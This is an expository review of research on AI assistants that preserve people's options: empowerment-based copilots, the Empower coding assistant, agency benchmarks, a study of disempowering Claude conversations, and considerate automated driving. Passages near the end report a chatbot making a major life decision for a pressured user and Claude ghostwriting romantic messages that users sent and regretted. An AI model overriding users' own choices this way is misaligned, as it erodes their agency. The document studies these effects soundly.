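After correction, the only significant difference was that players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). They also rated it higher for leaving them sufficient control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.175 after correction. The study therefore can't support the claim that people felt more in control with the empowerment copilot, which is what one would most want to know about an assistant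 built to increase their control. With only 20 players, it also doesn't show that the two copilots felt the same.

The players also rated the empowerment copilot 4.5 on whether it often overrode useful commands, which was lower than the ordinary copilot's 5.35 but above the midpoint of the scale. Their comments suggest that it kept the craft steady but weakened their left and right thrusters, and that most of them learned to work with this. When asked whether they preferred it, they gave an average of 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2. The most common answer was 7, so many players must have been lukewarm or worse.

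Assistance can improve people's performance while making them feel less in control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found in a robot-arm experiment that more assistance can weaken people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are the ones operating the device. It recommends a level of assistance that preserves this feeling and still comes close to the best performance. It also warns that these results may not carry over to disabled people, who are the most likely users of such arms.

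### Why too much weight kept the lander in the air

Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 for c, the weight on the term meant to protect the player's options, and got the best results with 0.001. As they increased it, the copilot concentrated more on keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented her from landing, the only option she cared about.

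This is partly because landing lowers the score. At each moment, the program simulated ten random futures and used the variance of the lander's final positions in place of empowerment. Random thrusts scatter the craft widely when it is high above the ground, but just above the landing site, most futures end in about the same place. A reviewer asked whether the bonus would therefore reward the copilot for preventing a landing.

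A simplified calculation shows how the weight c determines whether the copilot should land or hover. Suppose that landing earns L points and ends the game, that hovering earns a spread of v at every step, and that the copilot values each step at γ times the one before. Hovering forever is then worth c · v / (1 − γ), which is 100c if v is 1 and γ is 0.99. If L is 100, the copilot's best choice switches abruptly from landing to hovering as c rises above 1. The real game also penalizes running out of time, which moves the threshold but doesn't remove it.

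The other part of the explanation is that the variance measures how far random thrusts could carry the craft, whether or not the copilot would let the player make them. A hovering craft therefore gets a high score even while the copilot overrides every command. Empowerment as defined in information theory would fall to zero here, provided that the calculation treated the copilot as part of the channel between the player's commands and the craft's later positions. Using that measure would fix this fault but not the first one, because a craft on the ground really does have fewer places to go.

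The reviewers raised two more doubts about how far the results extend. First, the design of both experiments almost guarantees that being able to reach more states makes success more likely, so neither includes a situation in which more options would be a hazard. Second, variance can be high because a situation is dangerous, not because the person has more choices. One reviewer gave the example of a motorized wheelchair that uses this score. Its passenger will almost certainly reach the other side if she uses a pedestrian crossing, but many different things could happen if she crosses through traffic, so the score might favor crossing through traffic.

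### Learning the score from experience

AvE also needs a simulator to generate its random futures. That is easy in a game, but few robots have an accurate simulator of the rooms they work in. AvE's performance also depends heavily on the horizon, as Franzmeyer and colleagues found in their door and corridor tests.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the simulated futures with networks that learn from recorded behavior. Its target is effective empowerment, the information that the person's actions carry about later states as she behaves now. Three neural networks each turn their input into a representation, which is simply a list of numbers (100 of them in most of the experiments):

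- φ(s, a_R, a_H) takes the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) takes the state and the assistant's action, but not the person's.
- ψ(g) takes a later state, g.

The inner product of two such lists, written with a dot, multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. Training should make the inner product large when a later state is likely to follow from the present one, and small otherwise.

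The training examples are pairs, each consisting of a recorded moment and the state some random number of steps afterwards. The program takes a batch of pairs and scores every moment against every later state in the batch. If x_i is the representation of moment i and y_i that of the state that really followed it, training tries to maximize

log [ exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j) ]

for every moment, along with the same expression with the roles of moments and later states exchanged. This is a contrastive loss, which teaches a network to pick the true match out of a line-up. In a batch of four where the true match scores 2 and the others 0, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.71. Training pushes it towards 1 as far as the data allow. It can't get all the way when several later states in the batch could plausibly have followed the same moment.

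After enough training, φ · ψ equals the logarithm of how much more likely state g is after this state and these two actions than it is in general, apart from a constant. φ′ · ψ equals the same thing without knowledge of the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g).

The general likelihood of g cancels out. This leaves, again apart from a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of g's probability given the person's action to its probability without knowing that action.

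A person at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time, and each way leads to a room. If she turns left, the probability that she will be in the left-hand room a few steps later rises from one half to one. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, so the reward is log 2, or one bit. If blocks close both doorways, she will be in the same place whichever way she tries to turn, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0. The assistant can therefore get more reward by moving the blocks, without being told about doors, blocks or where she wants to go.

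Training cycles through recording the person and assistant together, updating the three representations, and improving the assistant's policy with the new reward. An assistant that considered only the reward from its next action did far worse than one that looked further ahead. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks also hurt performance, especially in grids with many blocks, possibly because the networks then treated the assistant's behavior as noise.

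One practical drawback of the method is that the assistant learns by trial and error alongside the person, so she has to put up with poor help at first. The researchers also assume that she and the assistant observe the same things. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping her.

### Results with simulated partners

The first experiments used the heavy-block simulation with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the new method and AvE ended up equally good, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, the new method earned significantly more reward, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and a method that infers the person's reward function from her behavior also failed on all but the easiest version.

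The researchers then used Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks put ingredients in pots and serve the finished dishes. A network trained to imitate recorded human players played the human's role. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
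| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The last column is the most informative. Compared with random moves, training on effective empowerment raised the score by 21 percent in the first kitchen, 40 percent in the second and 32 percent in the third. Reward inference matched random moves in two kitchens and did much worse in the other. That makes it a poor representative of goal inference, so these scores are weak evidence of how effective empowerment would compare with a good goal-inference method. They are stronger evidence against AvE, whose simulations of the future don't seem to work well in a busy kitchen.

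In one example from the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waits until the person has put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one to the same pot, although another pot nearby is almost full. Filling that other pot might have produced a dish sooner, but the assistant is rewarded when the person's choices make a difference, so it helps with the pot she started.

The paper acknowledges that it didn't test the method with real people, who may behave differently from its simulated ones. This matters more for effective empowerment than for AvE, because effective empowerment depends on how the person acts. An assistant trained with a model that imitates a player learns to magnify the effects of what that model tends to do.

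### What the mathematics guarantees

The same paper offers a geometric picture of the objective. Each action gives the person a different spread of possible futures, and the assistant tries to push these spreads as far apart as possible. The paper makes this precise with an equation that sets the mutual information equal to the largest divergence between the futures that follow a single action and her average futures. (Divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

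The equation holds only when the person chooses her actions with the probabilities that achieve channel capacity. In general, mutual information is the average of the divergences, weighted by how often she takes each action, so it can be far below the largest divergence. For example, if she has two actions that always lead to two different places and picks the first nine times out of ten, the divergences are 0.15 bits for the common action and 3.32 bits for the rare one. The mutual information is 0.47 bits, about a seventh of the 3.32 bits the equation gives. If she picked each action half the time, both divergences and the mutual information would be 1 bit.

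The picture therefore fits ordinary empowerment, which assumes the best way of choosing, better than it fits effective empowerment, which the assistant maximizes. This mismatch doesn't affect the experiments, because the reward estimates the average and doesn't use the equation.

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1 of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, connects the objective to what people want:

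√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments counting for less. J is her average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. It is 0 if she acts at random and higher if she chooses more reliably. Rearranged, the inequality means that her average reward is at least (e/β) · √E. With β = 2 and E = 0.04, this minimum is about 0.27. To double it, the assistant would have to quadruple E.

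The theorem assumes that possible goals are spread uniformly, so that no state is more desirable than another on average. It also assumes that every state can be reached under some combination of human and assistant behavior. The proof uses this condition in a form that rules out permanent losses, such as a crash from which nobody recovers. Finally, the theorem assumes that the person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected reward, and that the horizon is long enough.

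J is an average over all the goals a person might have, so the theorem doesn't rule out an assistant that raises J but leaves a user with a particular goal worse off. For example, an assistant could rearrange a room so that someone with one goal gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5, while someone with another goal gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, which raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6. Real goals also aren't spread uniformly, and the paper says that other distributions would need a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want.

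The theorem also doesn't establish that more empowerment brings more reward, because it only guarantees a minimum. For example, an assistant could raise the guaranteed minimum from 0.2 to 0.3 while the actual average falls from 0.8 to 0.7, without violating the inequality.

Another difficulty is that the proof lets the horizon grow without limit. For a person with a fixed goal, where she ends up in the distant future then no longer depends on what she does now. Her action carries information about that future only through what it reveals about her goal. That may be very little, in which case the theorem guarantees only that her average reward is slightly above zero. The theorem also can't be used to support the experimental results, because the assistants in the experiments were far from this limit. They valued each step at 0.9 times the one before, so an event twenty steps away counted for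 about 12 percent of an immediate one.

### Later tests with people and robots

Nobody seems to have repeated the Lunar Lander study with new players. Franzmeyer and colleagues and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* both re-tested AvE, but they used simulated agents and each had a rival method to promote. They agree that AvE is fragile outside the settings in which it first worked.

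The clearest follow-up with people is *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), in which 18 programmers tried a coding assistant built on a related principle. Other follow-ups have used only simulations. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a later version of the paper by Yang and colleagues, looks at small grid worlds in which an assistant can harm a bystander by helping one person.

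In robotics, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed using empowerment to train robots that move among people. Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used it to evaluate such robots. Designers usually judge how considerate a robot is by how far it stays from people, or by whether it reaches its destination without hitting anyone. Baddam's team also measured how much each pedestrian's movements still determined her surroundings a moment later. In simulated crowds, this score differed significantly between methods of steering the robot, and the differences matched intuitions about considerate behavior. The measure is therefore promising, but the pedestrians were simulated too, so the study did not test whether real people felt less crowded.

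Other kinds of copilot have had more testing with people. The thesis *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) describes one based on a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Seventeen people played a version of Lunar Lander and a related game both with the copilot and without help, a comparison the AvE study lacked. They rated the copilot higher on all five qualities in the survey. On a real robot, the copilot raised the success rate from 89 to 100 percent and shortened attempts by almost a third.

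Two studies from 2026 suggest that research on real robot arms has mostly pursued approaches other than increasing people's options. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's joystick commands with those of a large pretrained robot-control model. Fourteen people tried it in an office, and the researchers ran a case study in a user's home. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) had people empty a container by remote control while the robot inferred their intentions and adjusted its share of the work accordingly. The participants rated whether they felt in control and whether the robot understood what they were trying to do. The second rating would make little sense for an assistant that isn't meant to infer people's intentions.

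*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three versions of an Overcooked assistant with human partners. The assistant's decision rules came from a language model. The version that predicted what its partner would do, and chose its own action accordingly, had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and the version without prediction had the lowest. When a soup was ready, for example, the best version expected the person to deliver it and started preparing onions for the next pot. An assistant trained on empowerment has no such forecast to act on, and we don't yet know how the two would compare with the same human partners.

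## Can language-model assistants be trained this way?

A language-model assistant acts by writing text, and there are far too many possible texts to count the outcomes a person could reach. Empower, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoids counting them. It trains a coding assistant to write what the programmer would predictably have written anyway, and to stop where she has a real decision to make.

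Programmers often accept a large block of code from a coding assistant, then spend time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted to fix this problem. The assistant could ask programmers what they want, but questions interrupt their work.

### The stopping rule

Like autocomplete, the assistant suggests text to add to a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and continues typing. Training requires only a collection of finished programs. The training software cuts each program at a random point and treats the text before the cut as what the programmer has typed so far. Because the programmer wrote the text after the cut, they would presumably have accepted it as a suggestion, so the assistant learns to reproduce it. The software only has to determine how much of that text to use.

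It decides with the help of a language model, which is the assistant itself before this training. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole continuation. The rule picks the longest continuation for which

−log2 π̂(continuation | program so far) < η,

where π̂ is the model's probability and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. In other words, the continuation's probability must stay above 2^−η. Each extra token can only lower that probability, so the continuation grows until it would cross the threshold.

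Suppose a programmer is writing a function that averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in
```

In the finished program, she completes the loop, returns the average and starts a new function for the median. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the rule would treat each piece.

| Next piece | Probability, given everything before it | Probability of the whole continuation | Running total in bits |
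|---|---|---|---|
| `nums:` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| `total += n` | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| `return total / len(nums)` | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| `def median(nums):` | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5.16 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the loop and stop. The programmer can then decide whether to check for an empty list, which would make dividing by the length fail. With a threshold of 4, the assistant also writes the return line, which makes that decision for her, and stops before the median function. The researchers used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones.

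### What the rule has to do with empowerment

The justification runs through effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states as she behaves now. Here her action a is the next token she types, s is the program so far, and T is the later text. Then

I(a; T | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | T, s) ≤ H(a | s).

The subtracted term can't be negative, so her effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what she will type. If her next token is almost certain, she has little effective empowerment at that moment, so by this measure she loses little when the assistant types it for her.

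The rule's estimate of the uncertainty is rough because it uses a single example. If a programmer would write one token nine times in ten and another the rest of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits if the program in the training data contains the common token and 3.32 bits if it contains the rare one.

The inequality is also less informative than it looks. If the later text still contains the token she typed, the token can be read from that text, so the subtracted term is zero and her effective empowerment equals the entropy. An arbitrary variable name then counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm. The rule finds places where the model's predictions are uncertain, which are often but not always the places where a choice matters.

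Small uncertainties also add up. Forty tokens that are each 93 percent predictable reach a threshold of 4 bits, as does a single choice with a probability of one in sixteen. A long stretch of routine code can therefore end a suggestion just as a real decision would.

This assistant learns by imitating examples selected before training begins, whereas the assistants in the block and lander experiments learn by trial and error with a person. Its training therefore never rewards it for getting a particular response from a person, but it also gets no feedback about whether its help gave the person more control.

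### Tests with simulated programmers

The training set contained 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution. The method is supposed to learn from human-written code, but Google's language model Gemma-3-27B wrote these solutions, and the researchers didn't remove the incorrect ones.

Gemma then simulated the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and typed up to ten tokens of its own. The researchers repeated the procedure using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B both to write the training solutions and to simulate the programmer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

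| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Best alternative reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

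The October 2025 abstract reported that Empower raised the success rate by 192 percent on average over a baseline with ordinary training. The paper's detailed results don't support that average. With Gemma as the programmer, the mean gain over the 20-token baseline is 117 percent. Only one of the six comparisons, the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer, comes close to 192 percent. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning omits the figure.

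The baseline was weak, which makes the doubling less impressive. With the Llama programmer, the best untrained assistant beat every assistant with ordinary training. Against the best alternative in each row, Empower's gains range from 10 to 151 percent, and the smallest is well within the margin of error.

The researchers also used a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct solution scores 0.999 raised to an exponent, which is 0.1 times the number of suggested tokens the programmer read plus 0.5 times the number of tokens they wrote. A programmer who read 1,000 tokens and wrote 200 to reach a correct solution would score 0.82. Empower had the highest average on this measure in every comparison.

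Two features of the simulation favored Empower. First, each assistant had learned from text written by the same model it later helped, so its predictions of the "human" were unusually well informed. Second, the simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the program, so accepting a bad suggestion was permanent, which makes caution more valuable than it would be in a normal editor.

### Eighteen real programmers

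In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking around a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked without help for 25 minutes, then continued on the same problem for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers could see which assistant was which.

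One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers chose this pair, and the threshold of 4, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
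| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 percent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, meaning it counts only chance results in Empower's favor. The two-sided value is about 0.03, which is still statistically significant. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

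The other figures suggest that people liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. They accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, but Empower showed them only a third as much text. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, but its suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22 percent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 percent from the other assistant.

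The study is reasonably good evidence, for its size, that people prefer a more restrained assistant, but it is weaker evidence about empowerment. It doesn't show whether a simpler way of making suggestions shorter and rarer would have pleased people just as much. It also doesn't report whether participants solved more of the problem with one assistant than with the other, and participants weren't asked whether they felt more in control.

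The higher threshold also lets the assistant suggest less predictable text. A threshold of 0.32 requires a continuation to have a probability of at least 80 percent, while a threshold of 4 allows anything above about 6 percent. The paper describes its assistant as one that "completes the obvious and no more", which fits the version in the simulated tests better than the version people used.

### Is predictable text always safe to hand over?

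Programmers are usually happy to let an assistant write the predictable parts of their code, such as the end of a loop. The researchers expect the method to be useful for other kinds of writing too, and for software agents that take an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. In those settings, a person can care about doing something herself even when it is predictable.

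Effective empowerment is close to zero when a person's choice is highly predictable, as with a driver who always brakes, though people may still care who makes the choice. For example, condolence notes are very predictable, but the recipient may care a great deal who wrote one. Someone who always renews a subscription may still want to be asked each year.

The predictions also come from a model of how people in general write, and in these experiments the model wasn't given the problem the programmer was solving. Someone with unusual aims will therefore get suggestions that suit a more typical person. She can reject them, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final say over whether to use an AI-written text doesn't by itself give a person control over the action the text carries out. A person in a hurry may accept a sentence close to what she meant and never work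 out what she would have written.

### How general assistants score

Ordinary chatbots don't stop at the first uncertain word, and users often ask them to make decisions. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 chatbots support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future through action. One language model generated 500 test messages for each of six dimensions of agency support, and another graded the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

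| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values and acting on them | 41.6 |
| Defer Important Decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 38.7 |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner, friend or adviser | 37.2 |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 30.7 |
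| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 30.5 |
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for missing information | 12.8 |

The value-manipulation tests cover less than their name suggests, because they don't look for gradual or hidden changes to what someone values. A simulated user has a strange priority, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and must choose between satisfying it and getting something conventional, such as more money. The assistant scores well if it goes along with the strange priority and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional option. Meta's models averaged 56.2 percent on these tests. Models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, averaged 23.3 percent, although they did best overall. A low score may mean that an assistant openly argued for the conventional option, as a friend might.

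The scores also depend on contestable views about agency. Asking questions earns points here, while Empower's designers avoid questions, which they consider a burden. In the tests of important decisions, users explicitly ask the assistant to decide, and it loses points if it does. The 468 people who rated a sample of 900 replies often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The automated grader agreed with the average human score at 0.58.

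*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), adapted these tests for ten more recent models and conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desired behavior in 72.7 percent of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the undesirable behavior in 45.8 percent of the conversations that tested for that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 80 and 62 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, at 57 and 28 percent. These are pass rates for whole conversations, so they can't show whether assistants have improved since 2025.

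Longer conversations can reveal failures that a single reply would miss. One simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help her choose between a stable job and an offer in another city. The model first gave her a framework for comparing them and asked some questions. When she grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it told her to turn down the offer, then admitted when challenged that it had been too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed the simulated users to apply pressure, so the failure rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

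Even six turns of conversation may be too few. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before release might show that no single answer can do much harm, but an answer can do more harm the more the user trusts the system.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. By their definition, which differs from the information-theoretic one, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a false conspiracy theory is disempowered in this sense, but may be able to do as many things as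 before.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort the user's picture of reality or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

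The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorting reality, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent, users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people seldom return to a chat to report a regret. But because these problems are so rare, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would noticeably inflate the figures.

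About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. Empower has so far been tested only in software development, where handing work to an assistant carries little of this kind of risk.

The contrast is clearest in personal messages. In some conversations, Claude wrote dozens of complete romantic messages, emojis included, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seemed to send them with little or no change, and some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An assistant that wrote only predictable text might have left more of those messages to the user. It would still have written the conventional parts, though, and the study doesn't show which parts people regretted.

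Most of the researchers' evidence comes from one company's product, and the paper lists two of its four authors as affiliated with that company. Anthropic has separately piloted a program that lets three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude.

The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated thumbs up more often than average. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't determine why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

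These ratings matter because developers often train assistants with a preference model, which learns from human judgments to score possible replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When they chose the reply it scored highest from as many as 32, the rate of disempowering replies changed little. They suggest building preference models that explicitly take empowerment into account. Empower doesn't use ratings, so users' approval of disempowering replies can't skew its training. But to work outside programming, it would need some other way to learn which predictable text people would rather write themselves.

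## How can a car leave other drivers room to maneuver?

A person's options are easier to measure on the road than in a conversation, because physics limits where a car can be in a few seconds. A driver's maneuvering room is the set of safe movements still open to her. An automated car can estimate this set without guessing where she is going or what she wants to do.

### The field of safe travel

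The idea is much older than automated cars. *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* (Gibson and Crooks, 1938) described a driver as steering through a field of safe travel, all the paths her car could take unimpeded. It compared this field with the minimum stopping zone, the stretch of road she would need to stop.

Gibson and Crooks believed that drivers keep a constant ratio between the clear distance ahead and the distance they need to stop, and concluded that better brakes don't in themselves make driving safer. Suppose a driver needs 40 meters to stop and likes to have 60 meters clear. If new brakes let her stop in 20 meters, she will soon be content with 30 meters clear.

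*Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection* (Marti, Morice and Montagne, 2015) tested a related idea with 30 drivers in a simulator. Each driver approached an intersection while another car came from the side, and could accelerate to cross first, brake, or pull off the road as a last resort. All the cars accelerated equally well, but one group could brake at 5 meters per second squared, another at 10, and a third could stop instantly. The groups differed in how often they crossed, even though better brakes don't help a driver who accelerates. People therefore seem to consider options they don't end up using, which is a reason to score what a driver could do as well as what she does.

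In *The Field of Safe Motion*, a paper on the website of the robotaxi company Waymo, Johnson, Engström and Victor write that the field of safe travel remained purely conceptual for almost 90 years. They turn it into a calculation that checks whether a driver has an "out", meaning a collision-free escape route, given what her car can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. They aim to assess how well a driver protects her own way out, but the same check could show whether she still has one after a robotaxi pulls in front of her.

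### Computing where a car can still go

Johnson and colleagues took their mathematics from reachability analysis, which engineers use to work out every state a system could reach. Söntges and Althoff, in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*, define a car's reachable set as all the positions and velocities it could have at a given time without having hit anything. The drivable area is the part of the road these positions cover. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) also excludes speeds above the limit.

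Suppose the driver in the lane scene is driving at 25 meters per second and can speed up or slow down at up to 4 meters per second squared. In t seconds, she will travel between 25t − 2t² and 25t + 2t² meters. After two seconds, she could be anywhere from 42 to 58 meters ahead, a stretch of 16 meters.

Now the automated car, traveling at 20 meters per second, moves into her lane. If it enters 14 meters in front of her, its rear bumper will be at the 54-meter mark two seconds later, and her stretch will shrink to 12 meters. If it enters 4 meters in front of her, its bumper will be at 44 meters, and her stretch will be only 2 meters.

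Even within the 12 meters, she can't safely use every position. At the far end, she would be touching the other car's bumper while driving at least 25 meters per second, so she couldn't avoid a crash. Söntges and Althoff therefore compute a smaller set of only the states from which the car can continue safely until the end of the horizon.

The algorithm works in short time steps. It stores the possible states in blocks, each covering a range of positions and speeds both along and across the road. At each step, it moves every block forward as far as the limits on speed and acceleration allow, ignoring other traffic. It then removes the parts that would overlap an obstacle and covers what is left with new blocks. It also discards states that would inevitably lead to a collision later.

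Whenever the algorithm has to approximate, it overestimates the area. For example, it treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, although real cars can't slide sideways. If the area is still empty, no evasive maneuver exists, provided the prediction of the surrounding traffic is correct. An emergency braking system can then take over without taking away any choice the driver still had.

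If a car's software scores another driver's drivable area in this way, it will count swerves that her car can't make and merge more tightly than it should. For a car meant to leave others room, underestimating that room would be safer than overestimating it.

Maneuvering room is closely related to empowerment. If a car reliably goes where its driver steers it, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places she can reach and tell apart. With the road divided into one-meter cells, the driver in the example has 4 bits before the merge, 3.58 bits after the merge with the larger gap and 1 bit after the tight one. Half-meter cells would add one bit to each figure without changing the differences between them.

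The size of the area a driver can reach is a cruder guide to her options. An opening in the next lane may add only a few square meters, but it gives her a different kind of choice than a little more road behind the same truck would. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* keeps a list of the separate regions of free space in each lane. Counting the regions she can reach might better match what she would mean by her options.

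Engineers usually compute such sets to help the automated car itself. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) mentions uses such as correcting a learned policy's actions and estimating how much time a car has left to react. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022) describes a controller that maximizes the number of safe moves available to the automated car. The exact calculation is too slow to run while driving, so a trained neural network approximates part of it up to 414 times faster.

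To protect another driver's room to maneuver, the software would start the same calculation from her car's position and speed. It would need to predict the traffic around her and know roughly how hard her car can brake, accelerate and turn, but it wouldn't need her reward function or policy.

Test designers can also make a simulated test harder by moving the surrounding traffic until the vehicle's drivable area is small. A test with a large drivable area is easy, since many different plans would avoid a crash. If the area is empty, no vehicle could pass the test. Because the algorithm overestimates the area, a test can also be impossible when the algorithm still finds a small area.

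### Penalizing inconvenience

Sun and colleagues took a different approach to considerate driving. Their courteous car minimizes

C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt).

C_self is the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_H is the human driver's cost if the car follows its plan and she responds as well as she can. C_alt is her cost in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The objective penalizes the car for making her worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't reward it for making her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people care more about losses than about gains of the same size.

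The three alternatives considered are that the automated car isn't on the road, that it does whatever would help the other driver most, and that it carries on as it was.

Choosing the alternative amounts to deciding what the driver is entitled to expect, and the choice can reverse what the car does. Suppose she wants to turn right onto a road where the automated car is approaching from her left. In the first two alternatives, she would turn immediately, so making her wait counts as a loss and the courteous car slows down for her. In the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car can go first without penalty.

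In a lane change, all three alternatives are the same, because the driver would have kept her speed. Sun and colleagues varied λ in a simulated merge on a one-tenth-scale road. When both cars started at 0.85 meters per second, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap than the selfish car did, and the driver braked less, until she could keep her speed. When both started at 0.9 meters per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her.

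A car can be courteous to one driver by obstructing another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, so it had to use the lane of an oncoming human driver. A third car, behind the automated one, needed to do the same. When the weight on courtesy, λ, was high enough, the automated car backed up to block the third car until the human driver had passed. Its objective included courtesy only towards the human driver. The researchers acknowledge that this maneuver might not be practical on real roads.

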